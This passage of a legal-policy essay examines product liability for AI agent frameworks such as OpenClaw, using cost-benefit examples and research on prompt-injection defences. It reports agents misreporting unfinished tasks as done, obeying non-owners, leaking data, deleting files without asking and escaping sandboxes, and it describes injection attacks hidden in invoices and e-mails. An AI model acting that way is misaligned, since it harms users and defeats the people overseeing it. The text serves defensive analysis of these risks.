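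An agent that empties a bank account when its user asks for a weather forecast is like the car exploding at the lights. A jury could reasonably infer a defect without hearing how the context, the model and the payment tool interacted. An agent that obeys text hidden in a supplier's spreadsheet, after its operator has connected three accounts and two skills, is more like the collision in *Soule*. In an intermediate case, a claimant might compare a missing payment confirmation to the missing bar on the bus, because banking apps have taught people to expect one. That argument should get stronger as agents become familiar. In 1995 a California court was willing to treat airbags as common enough for consumers to have expectations about them. Until agents are that familiar, a claimant would be unwise to rely on consumer expectations alone.

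### Warnings

Under section 2(c) of the Restatement, a product is also defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and it is not reasonably safe without them. Herbosch notes that the warning has to reach the person who uses or oversees the agent, but need not reach the person the agent injures. OpenClaw's maintainers have published detailed warnings about prompt injection, which would help them against an operator who claims not to have been warned of the danger.

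How much developers must explain depends partly on who the operators are. The Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008) concerned a certified air-conditioning technician who had not been warned that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. The court held that a manufacturer need not warn skilled users of dangers they should already know about from their training. Most people running OpenClaw in November 2025 were probably programmers, so its developer could have relied on that rule. The simpler setup in version 2.0 weakens that argument, because a developer that invites beginners cannot assume they know what an engineer knows.

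Adding another warning costs almost nothing, so its absence can easily look careless. This can result in too many warnings, which, according to Open Casebook, confuse people or lead them to stop reading. Herbosch makes the same point about agents, citing research on doctors who become less alert after overriding many computer warnings.

A warning also does not excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic ignored a prominent label and mounted a tyre on a rim of the wrong size, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer knew of a safer design. The court held that the mechanic could still win, even though following the label would have prevented the accident. On that reasoning, a warning to operators about hostile e-mails would not protect a developer that left out a check on payments that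 would have been easy to add.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

A developer that gives its framework away may escape strict liability, and the claimant then has to prove negligence. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept somebody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). A precaution is due when:

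B < P × L

If a precaution prevents only some accidents, the right-hand side should include only the losses it prevents. Herbosch observes that the Restatement's design test relies on much the same reasoning, so the two claims will often succeed or fail together.

The following figures are invented. A framework has 200,000 installations, and each year 1 in 2,000 makes an unauthorised payment averaging $3,000, for a total annual loss of $300,000 across 100 payments. The developer could make the agent ask the user before every action, or only before it pays a new recipient. Either change would cost $60,000 in engineering, and an hour of a user's time is worth $20.

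| | Ask before every action | Ask before paying a new recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Share of losses prevented | 80 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Losses prevented | $240,000 | $210,000 |
| Time per user each year | 26 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost of all users' time | $1,733,000 | $67,000 |
| Total cost, with engineering | $1,793,000 | $127,000 |

Asking about new recipients costs $127,000 and saves $210,000, so a reasonable developer would do it. Asking about everything costs more than seven times what it saves. Compared with asking only about new recipients, it would cost an extra $1.67 million to prevent another $30,000 of losses. A claimant should therefore win on this point if they argue that the design should have asked about new recipients, but lose if they argue that it should have asked about everything.

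The result for the narrow step is fairly robust but not certain. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value beyond which the step would cost more than it saves.

| Assumption | In the example | The step is no longer due if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Installations with a bad payment each year | 1 in 2,000 | Rarer than about 1 in 3,300 |
| Average loss | $3,000 | Below about $1,810 |
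| Share of losses prevented | 70 per cent | Below about 42 per cent |
| Time per user each year | 1 minute | Above 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Number of installations | 200,000 | Below about 84,000 |

The last row favours small projects, because the engineering costs the same no matter how few people benefit. It also depends on charging the full $60,000 to one year. If the code lasted three years without further work, the step would be worth adding at about 28,000 installations.

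With the narrow step available, asking about everything would be justified only if the average loss exceeded roughly $167,000. Losses that large are implausible for household payments but possible for an agent that controls a factory or a hospital's drug supply. A developer could reasonably choose different defaults for those uses.

The share of losses prevented is the least certain figure, since it depends on people reading the questions. At three seconds per question, the broad step's 26 minutes a year amounts to 520 questions, and the narrow step's one minute amounts to 20. Someone who has approved 500 harmless actions may well approve the fraudulent one too. The broad step could therefore prevent fewer losses than the narrow one, even though it covers more actions.

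Under the formula, the user's time and a stranger's money are interchangeable. Jurors may dislike this tradeoff when the user gets all the convenience and the stranger suffers the loss. In many states, the economic loss rule would defeat the claim in this example before anyone evaluated the design.

### Misuse

A developer may argue that the operator misused the framework, for instance by giving an agent the password to the company's main bank account. This defence is weak if the misuse was foreseeable. The trial judge in *Barker* erred partly by telling jurors to consider only the loader's intended use, and not other uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. *In Compliance Magazine* explains that, under the Restatement's comments, the duties to design safely and to warn also cover foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification.

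Misuse can still defeat a claim if it is rare and plainly dangerous. In *Genie*, workers tried to move a lift while a colleague was on its platform, about 40 feet up, despite warnings on the machine. The lift tipped over and killed him. *Texas Supreme Court* (Phillips and Shoebotham, 2015) reports that the court reversed a significant jury award and ruled for the manufacturer, although juries ordinarily weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. Genie had sold more than 100,000 such lifts, and the record contained no comparable accident. In Hand's formula, this is a severe loss with a very low probability.

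Users often give an agent too much access. People install frameworks to let agents use their accounts and passwords, and beginners cannot easily tell how much access a task needs. A court should therefore treat excessive permissions as an ordinary condition of use. The case is different when an operator rewrites the code to remove a payment limit. An open-source licence permits this, so the developer could foresee it but could do little to prevent it.

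### Obvious dangers and disabled safeguards

Some courts have held that a manufacturer need not remove a danger that anyone can see. FindLaw reports that Texas rejects this rule, and that a manufacturer with no duty to warn of an obvious danger still has a duty to make the product safer. California takes the same view. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), its Supreme Court held that a power mower could be defective even though its unguarded hole was in plain sight.

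The defence is poorly suited to agent frameworks even where courts accept it. An operator may understand that an agent with access to a command line can delete files, but not know that an ordinary-looking e-mail can make it do so. An outsider whose money the agent sends away had no chance to notice either danger.

Developers have a better argument when the operator turned a safeguard off. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court rejected a claim against the manufacturer of a moulding machine because the buyer had cut a hole in the safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, since the manufacturer might have deliberately built it to work without the guard. A "never ask again" setting is like that removable guard, because the developer chose to offer it and knew some people would use it.

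Yao sensibly argues that an operator who knowingly puts an agent into an autonomous mode should bear more of the blame if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. But permission to send replies without review should not count as permission to invent defamatory accusations about a third party. Yao considers the design still defective unless the framework gave a detailed warning, restricted what the agent could do, or checked with the user again before the agent made such accusations. A stranger whom the agent harms may also be able to sue the operator for choosing the autonomous mode.

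A safeguard that is off by default needs separate treatment, because the operator may never have chosen to leave it off. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), the New York court protected a manufacturer that had offered a reversing alarm as an optional extra. The buyer, a bus company, knew about the alarm, understood how it would use its buses and decided not to buy the alarm. Harcourt's Tesla had an optional feature that required a PIN before anyone could drive, but she testified that she hadn't known about it and would have switched it on if she had. Most new users of an agent framework are probably more like Harcourt than like the bus company. A developer that keeps confirmation off by default should at least ask about it during setup, because if the option is hard to find in the documentation, leaving it off is poor evidence that the operator made a choice.

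### A criminal's intervening act

In the earlier example, a small business's agent pays a thief because of text hidden in the thief's invoice. The developer will say that the thief caused the loss. The claimant must prove first that a safer design would have prevented the payment, and then that the theft does not relieve the developer of responsibility.

Herbosch regards the first stage as a serious difficulty with AI, because even a well-designed agent makes mistakes. In the invented example, if asking about new recipients prevents 70 per cent of losses, a typical victim can say that it would probably have prevented hers. If it prevented only 45 per cent, the developer should still include the step, since it would cost $127,000 and save $135,000. But no victim could show from that figure alone that the step would more likely than not have prevented her loss, so a careless developer might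 not be liable to anyone.

A record of the agent's actions may solve the problem. If it shows that the agent paid a new recipient while its user was at the keyboard, a jury can infer that she would have refused the payment. For cases without such a record, Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a rule that some courts use in medical cases to compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. A victim who lost $3,000 and had a 45 per cent chance of avoiding the loss would receive $1,350.

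At the second stage, a later crime can break the causal chain between careless conduct and harm, but generally not if the risk of that crime was what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its guests' doors without locks cannot avoid liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar caused the loss. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this reasoning to data theft in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used it to file false tax returns. The employees said the centre had stored the data without adequate security. The court held that the centre still had a duty to take reasonable care despite the criminals' involvement, because its own conduct had created the opportunity for the theft.

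Prompt injection fits this pattern. The main reason to make an agent ask before paying a new recipient is that somebody may trick it, so the trick is the very event the missing step should have guarded against. The developer need not have foreseen this thief or his wording. Herbosch argues that foreseeing the category of harm is enough, and frameworks' own documentation describes that category in detail. Herbosch is discussing agents' errors and expressly sets aside vulnerabilities to hacking, but the reasoning carries over well because an injected instruction does its damage by causing an error that developers already expect.

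The chain of causation would be easier to break if the thief had stolen the firm's unlocked laptop and typed the order himself, because the agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions would have played no part. A developer might also persuade a court that it owed no duty to protect strangers from criminals. A volunteer programmer has a more distant relationship with somebody else's client than an employer has with staff whose personal data it demands.

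If the claim survives, the court still has to divide the blame. Most of it belongs to the thief, who has probably disappeared. Under the American Law Institute's rules on apportionment, someone who negligently failed to guard against a particular crime is also liable for the criminal's share. In some states, though, the victim might recover only the small percentage of damages that a jury assigns to the developer.

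### Proposals for a different standard

Herbosch thinks existing tort law can deal with today's agents after some adjustment. The argument relies on the least-cost avoider, the person who can prevent a harm most cheaply. For an AI system this is usually the developer, who chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread their cost through the price. Users should bear more responsibility the better they understand the risks, like a doctor who knows the error rate of the diagnostic tool they rely on.

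The argument needs some refinement for agent frameworks, because no single company controls all those choices. The model provider can train the model to resist injected instructions, the framework's developer can add a check before payments, and the operator can withhold the bank password. Each may be able to prevent a different kind of accident at the lowest cost. The developer of a free framework also can't spread the cost of accidents among users through its price.

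Herbosch does want some changes to the law. He would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable for it without proof of carelessness. He also thinks society should sometimes bear part of the cost, through insurance schemes or subsidies, because early users of AI do not capture all the benefits of improving it.

Yao wants courts to adopt a more specific "Reasonable Agent" standard. It would require four things of a developer:

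- The agent must describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before taking it.
- It must show its sources and how certain it is when people may rely on its advice.
- It must check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer, or whoever controls the records, must keep a tamper-evident log of requests, actions and approvals.

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the aim but not the sponsorship, and Yao would hold the developer or host responsible if nothing in the software limited such commitments. This standard is practical because a court can check whether a confirmation step exists without judging the quality of a model's output. Missing or selective logs would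 count against whoever controlled them.

The standard's weakness is its definition of high-risk actions. Yao includes actions that are irreversible, financially material or legally consequential, or that affect third parties. Every e-mail to a stranger affects a third party and is hard to take back, so a literal reading would require confirmation for close to everything, which was the wasteful option in the invented example. Yao acknowledges that users may become habituated to confirmation requests and calls for experiments. Without a comparison of costs and benefits, the standard could reward developers for adding confirmation requests that users don't read.

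Yao also draws on the rule that an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic" of his own. Similarly, Yao would excuse the user when an agent abandons the user's goal, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The analogy explains why the user should not be liable, but not why the developer should be. The developer's liability still depends on a test for defects, and under section 2(b) the claimant would again have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. In practice, Yao and Herbosch would probably agree in most cases where a payment check is missing.

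*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites a safety audit of OpenClaw that found misunderstood instructions, prompt injection and cascading failures, and concludes that existing product liability law cannot deal with them adequately. It proposes strict liability and compulsory logging for the most capable agents. Their suppliers would have to hold capital against losses, as banks do under the Basel rules, and could earn some legal protection by adopting approved forms of governance.

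After the developer of the invented framework adds the narrow step, $90,000 of losses remain each year. Under negligence, the victims bear these losses because the developer has done all it reasonably should. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for them, at 45 cents per installation, and would have a reason to look for cheap precautions that no claimant has thought of. Victims would also avoid a dispute between experts about alternative designs.

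But the developer would consider only its own costs. Either confirmation step would cost it $60,000, so it could save another $30,000 in compensation by making the agent ask before every action, while its users lost $1.67 million worth of time. Competition from less irritating products would discourage this, though perhaps not if every supplier faced the same rule.

A tier for highly capable agents is also awkward to apply to a framework supplied without a model. The same code might fall below the threshold with a small model and above it when an operator connects a stronger one, even if the developer changes nothing. Volunteers could not set aside money to cover that possibility. Strict liability makes more sense for a company that sells or hosts the complete agent, because it knows which model it is using and can include the 45 cents in its price.

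## Evidence on safer framework designs

A claimant who argues that a framework should have used a reasonable alternative design needs evidence that the alternative existed and worked. Security researchers have produced such evidence since 2024. They plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, then count how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes. A court needs both counts because a design can block attacks by also preventing the agent from doing useful work.

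### From AgentDojo to harder tests

The standard test used to be AgentDojo (2024), which has 97 tasks set in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. Several safeguards scored almost perfectly on it. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after starting. A safeguard could therefore score well just by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring any instructions the agent came across.

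Their replacement has 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, which they combined with hostile instructions to make 560 attack cases. Tasks average about 7 steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Every task includes a harmless instruction that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page asking it to log in. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and for a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection.

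| Safeguard | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan before reading outside text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
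| Tool Filter | Removes tools the task seems not to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's permissions as it works | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Sets limits from a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters incoming text | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
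| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Newer models resist these particular attacks much better, probably because their developers trained them on similar ones. The table is therefore a better guide to how much the safeguards hinder the agents than to how often an attack would succeed today. The researchers also told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, because otherwise the agents kept stopping to ask. The agents might have completed more tasks with a safeguard that consults the user when a plan has to change.

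### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two models. One, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. The other reads e-mails and web pages but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the reading model extracts as values that the planner never receives. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, hidden text in the invoice can spoil the summary, but it cannot add a payment, because the program has no payment step.

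If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, a false account number could still reach the payment tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before running a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of rules, which somebody has to write. A rule might, for example, block payments to any account number that came from an e-mail.

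The original design is also vulnerable when one agent delegates to another. The first agent may copy text from a web page into its request, and the second agent's planner then treats that text as an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with the original version and none with the new one.

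Most of that improvement came from older models. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, the original CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The new version reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

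Given those figures, CaMeL is hard to justify as a general default for a developer whose users run the strongest models. It would prevent few of the tested attacks and stop the agent from completing about one task in seven. It is easier to justify if a single successful attack could be very expensive, or if the agent's work is predictable enough to follow a fixed plan, such as paying approved suppliers every Friday. A general assistant often cannot follow a fixed plan, which is why CaMeL completed no tasks in AgentDyn.

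OpenClaw puts markers around outside text, which is a much weaker form of separation. Spotlighting, a similar method, lowered the success rate of attacks in AgentDyn from 11.9 to 3.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.5, but with Llama the rate rose from 11.9 to 14.9 per cent. Markers are easy to add, so a developer has no good reason to leave them out, but they are a poor substitute for checking what the agent does.

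### Limiting permissions and isolating the agent

A framework can limit the tools, files and accounts available to an agent, so that the agent can't misuse those it doesn't have. It can also run the agent in a sandbox, so that a successful attack damages only what is inside.

Software that chose the limits automatically did badly in AgentDyn. Tool Filter selects tools from the user's first request, and it usually removed some that the agent later needed. Progent adjusts permissions as the agent works, but had difficulty setting them correctly when there were many tools. DRIFT had the best balance of the three, but with it GPT-4o still failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

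These results provide little evidence about limits that a person sets in advance. The agent that Chris Boyd set up to send a daily news digest did not need to send hundreds of messages, so a cap on sending would not have made it less useful to him. A claimant in his position would do better to propose that cap than to argue for an experimental permission system.

The best measurement of sandboxing is of how often the agent interrupts the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that a sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent, because the agent could act freely inside it. The protection depends on somebody configuring the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs its own configuration. That burden is real for a framework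 whose users keep adding skills, and a developer would cite it in its defence.

### Confirmation steps

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many people approved without reading. The company's test of disguised dangerous commands is more informative. People caught only 13.6 per cent of them.

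In the invented example of the unauthorised payments, asking about new recipients was worthwhile under the Hand formula only if it prevented at least 42 per cent of the losses. If users caught only 13.6 per cent of fraudulent payments, the developer would not have to add the step. But a request that names an unfamiliar recipient and an amount, and appears 20 times a year, is much easier to judge than a line of code that appears hundreds of times. A claimant would therefore need to test payment requests rather than rely on data about coding agents.

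The wording of the approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a setup script that looks routine also approves every command in it.

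Developers should be careful about treating a click as informed consent. An approval alone does not show why the user clicked, though interviews or observation might. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. Automatic approval is not always a sign of carelessness. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users switched it on more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

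### Filters and model training

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, let through 1.9 per cent of attacks in AgentDojo and 9 per cent in AgentDyn, while completing more than half of the AgentDyn tasks. That makes it the most practical safeguard in the AgentDyn comparison. However, a framework's developer usually has no control over a model's training and can only recommend certain models or refuse to run others.

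A filter is a separate program that inspects text before the agent reads it or an action before the framework runs it. The filters ProtectAI and PIGuard often mistook harmless instructions for attacks, and agents using them completed few tasks or none. PromptGuard2 interfered little when there was no attack, but when one arrived it discarded the whole web page or e-mail, including the information the agent needed. An attacker could therefore ruin the user's task without taking control of the agent.

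Newer filters have done better. Claude Code's auto mode combines one filter on incoming text with another that blocks dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested it with disguised commands, auto mode caught 89 per cent of them. The table shows how filters changed the success rate of attacks on several Claude models, according to the system cards (safety reports on new models) that Anthropic published in July and September 2026. The browser tests used both filters, and the others used only the filter on incoming text.

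| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 129 scenarios (July) | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios (July) | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios (September) | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Screen control, 14 scenarios (September) | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, earlier attacker (September) | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
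| Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker (September) | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The two coding results differ because the security firm Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer. The attacker was trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, which few real criminals would have. Even so, the comparison shows that a low attack success rate proves little unless the court also knows how much effort went into the attack. Attackers have defeated many published safeguards by adapting to them.

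The September card also illustrates why a court should examine the product as people use it. A safety filter sends some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test without injection filters, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8 and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the weakness.

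Other researchers' results vary widely. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and judged that 19.6 per cent of attack runs had succeeded. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) recorded no successful attacks in 140 valid multi-step browser tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and several well-known published attacks also failed. The choice of model explains part of the difference. In tests on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public contests, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24 and 53 per cent against most other companies' leading models.

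This variation helps a framework developer who can show that the operator ignored its advice and connected a weak model, but it helps the claimant if the developer made that model the default. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found, in the contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite, that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

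### What happened to real OpenClaw agents

The benchmarks mostly use simulated accounts and frameworks built for testing. Three studies from early 2026 examined OpenClaw itself.

In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 34 tasks. The agent used the Chinese model MiniMax M2.1 and ran on a real computer without a sandbox. Where a task required a private account, it described what it would do instead of acting. It behaved safely in 58.9 per cent of cases overall and in 57 per cent of those involving hostile instructions. It passed every test for invented facts but failed every test in which the user's request was ambiguous, guessing what the user meant and making drastic changes without asking. In one such test, a user in a hurry asked it to delete large files that were slowing down a folder, without saying which ones were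 disposable.

This may be more useful than any of the injection studies to a claimant whose files an agent deleted. No attacker was involved, and the simple alternative is to list the files and ask before deleting them.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with different models. The agent resisted between 17 and 83 per cent of them, depending on the model. Adding an approval layer raised the figure to as much as 91.5 per cent, but no real people acted as approvers, and the data on Claude Code suggests that they would have missed some attacks. Every configuration stopped less than a third of the attempts to escape a sandbox. The study recommends isolation enforced by the operating system, because its own defence relied on recognising suspicious patterns.

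In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had e-mail accounts, a shared chat service and unrestricted command-line access. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

The study describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information and damaged their own systems. One agent that was supposed to protect a secret disabled its e-mail program, but the secret remained accessible. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. The study also describes attempts that did not work, including a request for help forging e-mails, which an agent refused.

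These studies prove that certain failures can happen, which makes it hard for a developer to call them unforeseeable. They cannot show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that were likely to cause trouble, and *Agents of Chaos* gave its agents more freedom than a careful operator would. *Agents of Chaos* also had no comparison group with stricter settings, so it cannot prove that a particular safeguard would have prevented a particular failure.

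Hu and colleagues point out that even rare failures add up. If each task has a probability *p* of going wrong, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5 per cent failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks is about 92 per cent. But the 5 per cent is an assumption chosen to illustrate the formula. To estimate the real rate, researchers would need records from a representative sample of installations, including days when nothing went wrong. The 290 reports of damaged files can't provide that estimate because people rarely report such days. The lack of a measured rate is a weakness in *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, which relies on an audit of OpenClaw to argue for strict liability. An audit can reveal a kind of danger that the law should address, but not how large the resulting losses would be.

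### Singapore's advice

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (May 2026) sets out how to use the framework more safely, drawing on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It recommends keeping OpenClaw off computers that hold sensitive data and away from financial transactions. It also advises operators to give each agent a narrow job, its own accounts and only the access it needs, and not to let it run with administrator rights. An ordinary container may not isolate the agent well enough without further controls on its network access.

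IMDA also wants a person to approve payments, the deletion of critical data and messages sent on an organisation's behalf. The software should enforce that approval where possible, because a model can lose or bypass an instruction in its prompt. Operators should test this step, for example by asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval. The agent should not be able to change its off switch or logs. By default, OpenClaw kept its logs in a temporary folder that the computer cleared at every restart, which could destroy the evidence an injured person needs.

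IMDA addresses its advice mainly to users, so a developer could cite it to show that the operator should have taken more care. But IMDA also calls OpenClaw's settings permissive by default, and says that anyone who accepts the risks should do so deliberately, not by overlooking a default. A claimant could reasonably ask why the developer left so much of this work to people who had just installed the program. IMDA did not measure how much its recommendations reduce harm, so they are better evidence of what was feasible than of what would have prevented a given loss.

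### What was available, and when

A court should judge each version of a framework against the safeguards its developer could have used when releasing it, though later experiments can still help prove that an older safeguard worked. When OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, its developer could have added a sandbox, a cap on messages or a confirmation step before deletions. These techniques were familiar, and Claude Code already asked for permission before running commands. CaMeL existed as research, but nobody had shown that it could run a general assistant, so a court could not fairly fault the developer of a hobby project for leaving it out.

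Developers had more safeguards to choose from by the spring of 2026. Anthropic released an automated reviewer as a preview on 24 March and made it generally available on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From then on, a court could fairly ask a company selling a similar agent why it had no comparable check. Volunteer developers have a better excuse for lacking one, since they would need to build or pay for a reviewer that works with many different models. The reviewer is also imperfect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission. After IMDA's advice of 14 May, OpenClaw's maintainers could hardly claim that they had not been told which defaults were risky.

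Common practice is not a complete defence for a developer, though *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives some support to the argument that competitors were no more careful. It found in July that five commercial agents lagged well behind published research on permissions. But in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for failing to provide working radio receivers, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most other owners did not provide them either. Radios were cheap and reliable by then. Confirmation before an unusual payment is probably comparable, unlike the version of CaMeL for teams of agents, which appeared only in October 2026 and still makes agents fail some tasks they would otherwise complete.

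Test results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers with 200 attempts breached a screen-controlling agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in 57.1 per cent of cases, even with safeguards. By September, attackers succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1. Results in coding tests worsened over the same months because the later attacker was much stronger. Attackers had no successes against Opus 4.6, but succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against the filtered Fable 5.1. An expert who relies on either result should explain which attacks a developer could have known about at the time.

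## European liability for defective software

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it online. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explicitly include AI systems. Manufacturers must compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

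The rules cover products that reach the European market from 9 December 2026. The original wording excluded that date, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes a recent correction. A product reaches the market when someone first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left room for dispute about software. An update can bring older software under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification", roughly a change in what the product does that increases the danger and that the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. An update that gave a chat assistant access to the command line would probably qualify.

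### Countries that miss the deadline

A directive obliges governments to pass laws and does not by itself bind private companies. Every member state must update its law by 9 December, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany passed its act on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

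Someone injured in a country that is late in implementing the directive cannot sue a private developer under the directive itself. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer could not enforce a directive against a private company when Italy had failed to implement it. National courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An Austrian judge might therefore read the country's 1988 act to cover software, but could hardly read a new set of presumptions into it.

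The victim might also claim compensation from the state for its delay, under the Court's decision in *Francovich* (1991). The European Commission can take a government that misses the deadline to court, as it did with France, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands over a cybersecurity directive, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE poursuit la France pour non transposition de la directive NIS 2*. Such a case puts pressure on the government but does not compensate the victim.

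### Free and open-source frameworks

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. To qualify, the software must let anyone read, use, change and redistribute its code. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's act contains the same exception.

A volunteer project easily fits the exclusion. Under the recitals, contributing to free software does not count as supplying it, nor does posting it on an open repository, unless the posting is part of a business. Supply by a non-profit organisation is also normally non-commercial. OpenClaw's foundation and its volunteers are therefore probably exempt, although the American AI LEAD Act would cover them.

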